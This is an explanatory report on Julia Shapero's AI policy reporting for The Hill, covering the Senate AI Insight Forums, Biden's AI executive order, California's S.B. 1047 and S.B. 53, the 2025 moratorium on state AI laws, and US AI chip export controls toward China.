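# Julia Shapero's reporting on AI policy for The Hill

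## Who Julia Shapero is and what she reports on

Julia Shapero is a business and technology reporter at The Hill, a Washington news outlet that covers Congress and the White House, and she writes its Technology newsletter. Since the autumn of 2023, much of her work has covered artificial intelligence and the federal government: whether Congress should stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, which chips American companies may sell to China, and how much say the government should have over new AI models. She reports what lawmakers, officials, companies and advocacy groups want, and the opinions in her articles are theirs.

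### Career and beat

Shapero is from San Diego and studied political science at UCLA, according to her author page at The Hill. She then earned a master's degree in journalism from Northwestern University's Medill School, focusing on politics, policy and foreign affairs. While there, she wrote about elections and Congress for four outlets, including USA Today and the news agency United Press International. Before covering technology, she worked on breaking news at Axios and The Hill.

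She gives no date for the switch, but the newsletter's greetings narrow it to about a week. The Hill ran a technology story under her name as early as 25 January 2023, but this is weak evidence of when she switched, because breaking news reporters write about whatever has just happened. In mid-September 2023, Rebecca Klar, then the newsletter's regular author, was still greeting readers alone in an issue about the opening of the government's antitrust trial against Google (Klar, 2023). On 19 September, the greeting in *Majority in poll say Big Tech has 'too much' market power* named both Klar and Shapero (Klar and Shapero, 2023). Shapero therefore joined the newsletter just as the Senate was starting its first big round of talks on AI.

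Miranda Nazzaro covers the same subjects as Shapero at The Hill. She moved from breaking news to the technology beat in September 2024 (Roush, 2024, *Nazzaro moves to tech beat at The Hill*), and by February 2025 the two were sharing the newsletter's byline (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2025). Nazzaro left that July for FedScoop, a publication on government technology (Roush, 2025, *FedScoop hires Nazzaro as a reporter*), but was back by March 2026 as senior technology reporter (Roush, 2026, *The Hill hires Nazzaro as senior tech reporter*). Either of them could easily have written an AI story in The Hill from 2025 or 2026, so the byline is the only way to tell.

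Shapero's latest known bylines are on three articles from 10 June 2026. One is about new federal rules for prediction markets (sites where people bet on future events), another is about the prediction market Kalshi, and the third is about computing power as the limiting factor in the AI boom.

### Three kinds of article

Most of her articles are short news stories published on the day of the event or the day after. On 8 June 2026, for example, she reported on a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI without human involvement.

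She also writes longer articles that present the views of people on each side of a dispute. One is "California AI efforts run up against GOP's hands-off approach," dated 26 September 2025. Its headline refers to the conflict between a Democratic state that wants to regulate AI and a Republican Party in Washington that mostly does not.

The newsletter goes out on weekday evenings and is largely assembled from the other two kinds. *House drops 300-page AI framework draft* (Shapero and Nazzaro, 2026), the issue of 4 June 2026, opens with a condensed story about a draft AI law, ending in a pointer to the full report. The greeting is followed by the opening lines of four more articles, some cut off mid-sentence, and then a couple of headlines from the Associated Press and CNBC.

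QOSHE's *Julia Shapero*, an aggregator site's list of her work, includes two of those four articles, one on AI job losses and one on a Los Angeles-area city that voted to ban data centers, but not the other two or the lead story. Her name in the newsletter's greeting is therefore weak evidence that she reported any particular item in it. This matters most for 2023, because much of the surviving AI policy material from that year with her name on it is newsletters.

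### How much of it is about AI

The QOSHE list has 50 of her headlines, from 29 April to 10 June 2026. Each headline is counted once below, under its main subject. "AI and data centers" includes AI companies and AI chips. One headline could fit more than one group because it reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase laid off hundreds of people and cited advances in AI.

| Main subject | Headlines | After removing repeats |
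|---|---|---|
| AI and data centers | 22 | 20 |
| Cryptocurrency | 8 | 6 |
| Prediction markets | 8 | 8 |
| Coinbase layoffs | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 45 |

The right-hand column is there because 16 of the 50 are newsletters, and five of those lead with a story that also appears in the list as a separate article. AI's share is 44 percent with or without them. "Everything else" includes the Federal Reserve, Elon Musk's settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the attempt to break up Live Nation and Ticketmaster.

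AI is her biggest subject, but she is not a full-time AI reporter. Of the 22 AI headlines, 16 are about government or politics in some way. Four of those are about states and cities (Florida, California, Illinois and the data center vote near Los Angeles), and only one is about chip exports. Of the other six, four are about AI companies preparing to sell shares to the public, one is the article on computing power and one is about "physical AI".

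Six weeks is a small sample, and these weeks were unusual because President Trump dropped one AI order and signed another, and a cryptocurrency bill cleared a Senate committee. The list also lacks the 4 June newsletter, which Shapero signed and which led with AI, so the true share may be a little higher.

### Four terms

Her articles assume some vocabulary that people outside Washington may not have.

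Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same subject, and much of the argument is about how broad it should be. The House draft in the 4 June newsletter would override state rules aimed at the development of AI models for three years. It would leave alone state laws on how people use AI once a company has released it, "laws of general applicability" (laws that bind everybody, whether or not AI is involved), and the right to sue under common law. A broader proposal, the 2025 moratorium, would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years.

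A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, usually costly to train. Lawmakers use the term to limit rules to a handful of large companies. According to Shapero and Nazzaro, the same House draft would require larger "frontier developers" to publish their procedures for evaluating and managing a model's "catastrophic risks".

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. A president cannot make new law, which is Congress's job, but can direct agencies to act under existing laws (GZERO Media, 2023). Presidents can issue orders in weeks, while AI bills have stalled in Congress for years. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on federal defenses against more advanced AI is a recent example.

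Export controls require a government license to sell certain goods to certain countries or buyers. In October 2023 the Commerce Department found that Chinese companies could get around its controls on advanced AI chips, which covered China and Macau, by buying through subsidiaries elsewhere. It extended the license requirement to nearly two dozen countries under US arms embargoes and to companies with a parent based in one of them, according to The Hill's *Biden administration further curbs chip sales to China*. The Biden administration worried that China would use the chips to strengthen its military. The much broader diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped AI chip sales to most countries, but the Trump administration rescinded it before it took effect.

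### Where the federal debate started

In 2023 Congress had not passed a general AI law and had no agreed plan for one. Fortune (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, wanted a bipartisan bill within the next year. He decided to begin by educating senators. With Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine closed-door meetings that autumn, called the AI Insight Forums. The senators heard from 165 guests, according to Fortune (2023).

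The first forum, on 13 September, got most of the attention because its guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Google's Sundar Pichai, among almost two dozen executives, advocates, civil rights groups and labor leaders. Schumer told reporters that more than 60 senators attended the morning session, according to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023). He said he asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and "every single person" raised a hand. He said he came out "exhilarated", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*.

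A show of hands on that question doesn't commit anyone to much. The Associated Press reporters Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) wrote in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI* that the executives had "loosely endorsed" regulation, and "loosely" seems about right. Musk wanted a federal department for AI. According to Parisi (2023) in *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum*, Zuckerberg stressed transparency, while Pichai talked about what AI could do for health and energy. A new department would require major legislation, whereas a company can support transparency without any law.

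The later meetings each covered one or two subjects. After the second, on 24 October, Schumer said that both parties agreed government had to lead on regulation and that it needed "significant resources". He said the lowest figure anyone had mentioned was $32 billion, and that even the Republicans in the room agreed (Klar and Shapero, 2023, *Schumer touts bipartisan support for AI regulation*). On 1 November the senators discussed jobs and "high impact" uses such as health care and finance. The seventh forum, on 29 November, covered copyright, and its guests included Sony Music, Spotify and a negotiator for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had just won its members protections from AI.

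*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, shows that the guests at the forum, which covered AI's risks, held very different views on AI. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Martin Casado is a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had written weeks before the forum that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", which The Hill quoted in its newsletter.

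Young, one of the two Republican hosts, said in late November that he was "a little surprised" by how well the senators were getting on. He had expected more of a fight over the role of government and over protecting workers. But Klar and Shapero (2023) report in *Young 'surprised' by bipartisan agreement on AI* that he predicted more disagreement once bills reached the committees, and less willingness to compromise once "television cameras are turned on".

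The reported consensus deserves caution. The public could not watch the forums, so the claims of agreement come largely from the senators who organized them and wanted a bill. The senators also agreed when nobody had to vote on anything. By December, Schumer himself was calling a comprehensive bipartisan law "exceedingly ambitious".

In a 2024 newsletter, Klar and Shapero cited a report on AI lobbying that counted 322 lobbyists engaging with the White House in the first quarter of 2023 and 931 in the fourth. Mike Tanglis of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Hill that it was "generally not a good idea for the public" for the leading voices on an issue to be those who stand to make billions from it.

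No article on the forums under Shapero's own byline has turned up, only newsletters that she signed with Klar.

### Biden's order and its end

On 30 October 2023, while the Senate was still discussing AI, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which begins by stating that AI has "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Its best-known provision required large AI developers to share the results of their safety tests with the government, as *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) explains. Much of the rest assigned work to federal agencies. It gave six departments tasks on matters such as civil rights and critical infrastructure, and many of these tasks were to produce studies, reports and recommendations.

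Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, called it the "strongest set of actions" on AI safety that any government had ever taken. That quotation comes from The Hill's newsletter of the same day, which Lane (2023) wrote while filling in for Shapero and Klar. Lane referred readers to a report by another colleague, Brett Samuels.

Shapero and Klar wrote the follow-up, *Administration officials huddle on AI risks*, which relayed a White House official's account of the first meeting of Biden's new White House AI Council. The council met on 12 December to work out how to carry out the order. Cabinet members heard a classified intelligence briefing, discussed how to test new models for safety and how to hire people who understood the technology, and went over the plans for a new AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department.

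All of this depended on who was president. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the order that same month. He replaced it with an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", according to Glover's *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*.

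## State AI laws or one national standard

When Trump revoked Biden's order, Congress had not passed a general AI law, and states were writing their own. *‘We have no peers’*, Shapero's 26 September 2025 article on California, is her fullest account of the resulting fight. California's legislature had just passed S.B. 53, which requires developers of large frontier models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. Republicans in Washington had failed that summer to bar states from regulating AI, and some wanted to try again.

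### From S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53

S.B. 53 was the second attempt by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. He introduced the first, S.B. 1047, in February 2024. According to Tech Policy Press, the original version would have required developers to test their most powerful models before releasing them and make a "positive safety determination" that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities". That determination would have been hard to make, because tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't easily prove that a model has none. The bill also sought to hold developers liable for severe harm.

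Wiener softened the bill in August after advice from the industry. Bustamante (2024) reports in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* that Wiener dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. Support in the state Senate still fell, from 32 votes to 1 for the original bill in May to 30 to 9 for the amended version.

Roll Call (2024) lists an odd mix of opponents, including large companies such as Google, the open-source group Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, told Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit". Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna also opposed it. In Shapero's summary, they argued that the bill was too restrictive and that federal lawmakers should handle the issue.

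Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, among the bill's supporters, alongside Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety. Shapero's description of the company's support as "lukewarm" is more accurate, because after the amendments Anthropic said only that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered only the biggest models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote in his veto message (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). He also objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of AI systems and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". These complaints don't fit together very well, because the possible danger of small models is a reason for a law to cover more, while a burden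 on basic functions is a reason for it to cover less. Newsom did not rule out acting without Congress, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

Overriding Newsom's veto would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses, which the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes as a major hurdle. The bill had received 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly, six fewer than an override would have needed there.

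S.B. 53 requires disclosure instead of testing. It applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers with revenues above $500 million a year must disclose more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the law's definition of a catastrophic risk as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage. The law still singles out large models, so it does not address Newsom's point about small ones.

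Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto and three days after Shapero's article, in which he hinted that he would. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the law provides "commonsense guardrails" that leave room for innovation. Khanna told The Hill that the new bill was a "strong start" because its revisions "avoid downstream excessive liability". That addresses his complaint that the old bill was too restrictive, but it doesn't explain why a state should now handle something he had wanted to leave to Congress. Another year without a federal law may be reason enough.

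No report by Shapero on S.B. 1047 from 2024, or on the signing of S.B. 53, has turned up.

### The 2025 moratorium

The moratorium began as a provision in Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). Shapero (2025) explained in *What to know about the GOP push to ban state AI laws* that the ten-year ban would have covered laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, including those already on the books. The exemptions all favored AI, allowing states to remove barriers to it or speed up permits for it.

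Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in committee that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in state legislatures, and warned of "50 different states going 50 different directions". A company that offers the same product everywhere would have to follow every state's rules. The worry is reasonable, but the number of pending bills is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies only have to obey the bills that pass.

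The ban was harder to pass in the Senate because Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that aren't really about the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz of Texas chairs, therefore replaced the outright ban with a condition on $500 million in federal funding, Roll Call reported. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what such bills can include, allowed a version that required states to stop regulating AI only if they took the money, which was for AI infrastructure and broadband.

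Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, still objected. On the last Sunday in June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the pause from ten years to five and to exempt some state laws, such as those protecting children or limiting deepfakes, according to News From The States. She abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later, saying in a statement to MeriTalk that its wording "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

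Blackburn then joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins on an amendment to strike the moratorium. Inside Privacy reports that the amendment passed 99–1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell saying that the Senate "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws".

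The 99–1 vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because even Cruz voted to strike it. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters had little reason to go on record for a provision that was going to lose. Shapero's California article gives the result without this context. In their June 2026 newsletter, Shapero and Nazzaro write that the Senate came "close to passing" a moratorium, which seems to contradict the result but fairly describes the day before the vote. They are less accurate in calling it a moratorium on "new" state regulations, since Shapero reported in 2025 that it also covered existing ones.

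No report by Shapero on the vote itself has turned up. Nazzaro wrote The Hill's June 2025 story on the Republican split, *AI moratorium sparks GOP battle over states' rights*.

### The arguments that September

Cruz said in September that the moratorium was "not dead at all". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said they "don't want California to set the rules for AI across the country".

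At a hearing, Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, called it "a fairly fantastical notion" that his state's legislature was the right body to regulate "the most powerful technology in human history", when even its creators largely don't understand how it works. That argument would also rule out Congress, which doesn't understand the technology either. His better point was that California could end up driving AI policy for the entire country, a risk he called "very real". He was probably speaking at the House Judiciary panel hearing that Darrell Issa, another California Republican, chaired on 18 September. Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025) adds the argument that conflicting state laws would slow American companies down and make the country lose its lead over China.

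Newsom argued that California should act because so much of the industry is there. He said the state has "a sense of responsibility and accountability to lead" and supports "risk-taking, but not recklessness". Anthropic and Matt Calkins, chief executive of the software company Appian, saw state law as a second choice. Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 but would have preferred a federal law, writing that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Calkins had thought a year earlier that states should stay out of AI regulation. He changed his mind because the federal government was not taking the lead, though he was "sorry to see it come from the states".

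The article mentions Republican opponents of the moratorium in one sentence, which names Blackburn and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia but quotes neither. In a post on X that The Hill (2025) later quoted, Greene wrote, "Federalism must be preserved," and argued that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else". Blackburn said Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and online privacy, so a good enough federal law could satisfy her, but probably not Greene.

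### Who The Hill quotes

An aggregator's repost, *'We have no peers'*, files the California article under Shapero's name. She quotes nine people and companies.

| Quoted | Position | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom | For state action | Remarks two days earlier |
| Krishnan | For preemption | Remarks the week before |
| Kiley | For preemption | A hearing the week before |
| Cruz | For preemption | Remarks the week before |
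| Anthropic | For S.B. 53, but prefers a federal law | Its blog |
| OpenAI | Critical of California's approach | A warning to Newsom |
| Khanna | Accepts S.B. 53 | Told The Hill |
| Calkins | Reluctantly accepts state rules | Statement to The Hill |
| Andrew Lokay, Beacon Policy Advisors | Analyst, takes no side | Apparently told The Hill |

The article relies entirely on public remarks for the views of preemption's supporters. Khanna and Calkins, the two people who clearly spoke to The Hill, had both moved from opposing state rules to accepting them. This may give readers the impression that opinion was shifting more than it was.

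Shapero names Wiener, who wrote both bills, but doesn't quote him. After the 2024 veto, he argued that developers of extremely powerful AI "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis". That is a stronger case for state action than Newsom's line about responsibility. The article also doesn't quote an independent safety researcher. OpenAI warns that S.B. 53 could become a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to a California environmental law that critics blame for making it hard to build, but nobody in the article discusses whether publishing a safety framework makes a catastrophe less likely.

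### What happened to preemption next

Shapero cites Lokay's forecast that California's push could add momentum to preemption but that many obstacles remained. She added that a federal framework "still appears far off". Both assessments have held up more than a year later.

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. Trump backed them, writing, "We MUST have one Federal Standard". Greene and two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The final bill did not include the measure.

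Trump signed an executive order on 11 December instead. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* describes three main parts:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department has 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- It must also set conditions that states have to meet to stay eligible for money from a federal broadband program.

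The broadband condition resembles the Senate's version of the moratorium, but it was imposed without a vote in Congress. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, suggested that the administration would leave some laws alone, such as those on children's safety. NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws*, apparently a republished report from The Hill whose author is unconfirmed, quotes him promising "tools to push back" on the most excessive rules. The order doesn't cancel any state law. The task force has to persuade a judge, and a state can still forgo the money.

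Some Republican state lawmakers carried on regardless. Thad Claggett, an Ohio state representative with a bill to deny AI any form of legal personhood, was one of 50 who signed a letter on the issue. He told Axios that "we are very interested in protecting our people" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). That same month, March 2026, the White House set out a framework for the national law it wanted, but only Congress could pass a law that overrode the states'.

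The House discussion draft of 4 June 2026 was the most detailed attempt at one national standard. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Unlike the moratorium, its three-year override of state laws on model development would come with federal rules. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would license independent organizations to audit the developers. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would require two audits a year and is 269 pages long, which The Hill rounded up to 300 in its headline.

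House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, even though Trahan's name was on it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Four days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed separate talks on a deal in which the White House would support bills on children's safety and deepfakes in return for preempting some state AI laws. Blackburn was leading the talks, which was consistent with her position a year earlier, when she had made federal protections her condition for accepting preemption.

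None of it had produced a law by September, when Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers. In late October, Addicting Info's unsigned explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law and that Colorado's AI law was being fought over in court. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that this won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

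Lokay also predicted that California's rules could become "a potential de facto national standard", because companies might find it simpler to follow them everywhere. New York has a version of the law, and The New Republic found similar bills in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois. The House draft would override S.B. 53's rules for developers, but it borrows the law's main idea of a published safety framework.

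### Whether one state may set the rules

California can't legally regulate what happens in Texas, but a developer trains one model and sells it in both places. If the developer changes how it tests that model to satisfy California, Texans get the changed model too, even though they can't vote in California. This is the best argument for preemption, and it would hold even if S.B. 53 were an excellent law.

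Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made a constitutional argument for a national standard. "AI doesn't understand state borders," he said in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), adding that the Constitution puts Congress in charge of interstate commerce. That power lets Congress set a national rule, but it doesn't by itself require states to wait for one. Courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, but a law's effects in other states are not enough on their own. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farms in other states.

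Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing in May 2025 that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, IAPP reported. But the European Union has its own AI law, while the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them. The Brennan Center points out that when Congress overrode state rules on aviation, copyright or medical devices, it wrote federal ones to replace them, whereas the moratorium would have created a "regulatory void". California House Democrats warned the Senate of the same gap, a year after eight members of their delegation had opposed S.B. 1047.

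This objection is very strong against the moratorium but much weaker against the June 2026 draft, which does contain federal rules. The argument over the draft is whether those rules are strict enough to justify three years without state ones. The California Attorney General's office wants any federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states can go further. That would protect people in states that want more regulation, but it would leave companies with the patchwork that Obernolte complained about, so no federal law can fully satisfy both sides.

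All of this assumes that Congress can pass a law. On the morning of the 99–1 vote, Blackburn told the Senate, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," according to IAPP. Seventeen months later, Congress still has no general AI law to replace California's.

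## AI chip sales to China

Unlike overriding California's law, changing chip policy doesn't take an act of Congress. A president can do it through the Commerce Department, which decides which chips need an export license. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allowed them again for a share of the revenue, and then approved the more powerful H200. In 2026 it acted twice against Chinese companies that were getting computing power through other countries.

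Most of the dispute is about Nvidia because it dominates the market. Shapero's newsletter of 12 August 2025, which is preserved as QOSHE's *Nvidia caught in US-China chip war* (2025), quotes Bernstein Research analyst Stacy Rasgon as saying that the company supplies "the bulk of the merchant AI infrastructure that everything's running on". Nvidia wanted to sell to both countries while each tried to outdo the other in AI. Rasgon thought it was doing a "spectacular job of walking that tightrope".

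### The diffusion rule

The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration released in its final days, applied far beyond China and exempted only a small group of allies from its caps on chip sales. One reason to limit sales to other countries is that Chinese companies can end up using chips sold there.

The chip industry objected strongly, and so did many Republicans. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to scrap the rule before it took effect on 15 May. They warned that American companies risked losing "critical global partnerships that cannot be easily regained", Freifeld reported in *US lawmakers urge White House to ditch Biden's AI chip rule*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May without a replacement ready.

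On 31 July, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mike Rounds, who co-hosted the AI Insight Forums, asked Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to keep parts of the Biden-era AI diffusion rule. The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*, apparently by Shapero, quotes them conceding that critics had been right to call the rule "overly complicated and burdensome". They still wanted a replacement with "strong, robust security requirements on overseas facilities". They also wanted companies to have an incentive to keep most of the computing infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

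Some House Republicans had asked Lutnick that month for a "stable exporting structure". But The Hill cited a Semafor report that the administration might not replace the rule.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Biden's 2022 controls did not cover the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In the spring of 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a license to sell the chip there. Lim (2025) reported the cost to the company in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*.

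In July, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. Lutnick suggested this was part of a deal over rare earths and said China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Republicans were as divided over chips as they were over state AI laws, and that week John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick a letter objecting to the reversal. The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs* describes the letter, but the article has no confirmed author, so it can't count as Shapero's.

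The 31 July article on Warren and Rounds wrongly says the administration first restricted the H20 in May, when it did so in April. Lim's report appeared on 16 April, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review* refers to the "April 2025 ban". Fortune (2025) and Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) also give April. The mistake may come from the diffusion rule, which ended in May and which the article also discusses. It makes the ban look about a month shorter than it was but does not affect the article's account of the letter.

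In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. He said he had wanted 20 percent but Huang had talked him down. PYMNTS cites a Bernstein Research estimate that by the end of the year Nvidia would sell China more than $15 billion of H20s and AMD would sell $800 million of its own chips. The government's share would be about $2.4 billion.

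In a letter of 11 September, published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025), fifteen House Democrats told Trump that the arrangement was illegal, noting that the Constitution bars taxes on exports and that a 2018 law forbids fees for considering an export license. They also argued that if a chip endangers national security, "there is no percentage of sales" that makes up for it, and I find that argument hard to answer. Even a strong legal case may not lead to a lawsuit. PYMNTS cites experts who told The Hill that it was unclear who, apart from Congress, would have standing to sue.

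### The H200

Boak (2025) reported in *Trump approves sale of more advanced Nvidia computer chips* that on 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The government's cut rose to 25 percent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that lets it review applications case by case, with security and supply conditions, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

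Hoodline's *Feds move to choke off Nvidia China chip workarounds* (2026) cites a Reuters report from that spring that Washington had cleared sales to about ten Chinese firms but none had received any chips. Claims about what the H200 would do for China were therefore still predictions then.

No report by Shapero on the H200 approval has turned up.

### Chinese companies outside China

After the diffusion rule was introduced and then withdrawn, it was unclear whether the Commerce Department still enforced its 2023 license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes how a Chinese AI company could, in principle, have a subsidiary in Malaysia buy the chips it couldn't buy at home.

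On Sunday, 31 May 2026, the department issued guidance on the question. Shapero reported the next day, in The Hill's *US moves to close potential AI chip sales loophole* (2026), that the administration was closing a "potential loophole" by "clarifying" that these sales need a license. She traced the confusion to the rollout and rescission of the diffusion rule. Reuters, in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, also used the phrase "potential loophole", but added that the department "had created" it. It said the administration had "left the door open" for a year and that America's best chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries for almost that long.

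Shapero's word "clarifying" is right on the legal text. *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, asked whether it was still enforcing the older requirement, wrote, "The answer is yes." The Next Web's description of the guidance as "extending" the license requirement is less accurate. But "clarifying" is also the department's own account, and it is convenient for the department because, if the requirement never lapsed, any seller who ignored it was at fault and the department only had to issue a reminder.

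According to investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026), the guidance does not require data centers to stop using or servicing chips they have already installed. That is lenient treatment for chips that, on the department's reading, nobody should have shipped without a license. It makes the department's version harder to believe, and Reuters' account is the better guide to what went wrong.

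The number of chips that got through is much less clear. The reported figure of "hundreds of thousands" comes from one unnamed industry source. Nvidia told Al Jazeera (*US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*) that the guidance matched its "existing approach" of getting licenses for Chinese-headquartered companies. If both the figure and Nvidia's statement are true, the chips came from other sellers or got past Nvidia's checks.

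### What each side wants

The case for restricting sales rests on the claim that China's main shortage is computing power. Chinese companies have good engineers and release strong models, but they can't make enough advanced chips, so each shipment from Nvidia helps. Lutnick called the H20 "fourth best", and the White House's David Sacks called it a "heavily deprecated chip" in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Neither description answers the argument, because both compare the H20 with newer American chips, and what matters to a Chinese company deciding what to buy is how it compares with chips China can make for itself. Moolenaar made that comparison and wrote that the H20 "far surpasses China's indigenous capability".

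Moolenaar proposed allowing sales of chips that were a "slight technical improvement" on China's own, rather than banning all sales. This is close to the administration's policy of selling weaker chips. The two sides disagree mainly about how much weaker the chips should be and whether to compare them with American or Chinese chips.

The administration argues that selling chips to China will keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Lutnick said he wanted them "addicted" to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025). Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch, and each chip Nvidia sells in China is a sale lost to its Chinese rival Huawei. Huang made the argument about Huawei directly to Trump, according to a Wall Street Journal account that PYMNTS relays. Nvidia's gain from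 the policy doesn't make the argument wrong.

Keeping China "hooked" on American technology, however, requires Beijing's cooperation, and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that it conflicts with China's own aim of ending such dependence. In September 2025, with H20 sales allowed again, China barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. Beijing's ability to impose this ban suggests that the companies were not very dependent on those chips. Andrew Ng's newsletter piece *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* took the ban as a sign of newfound confidence in Chinese chips.

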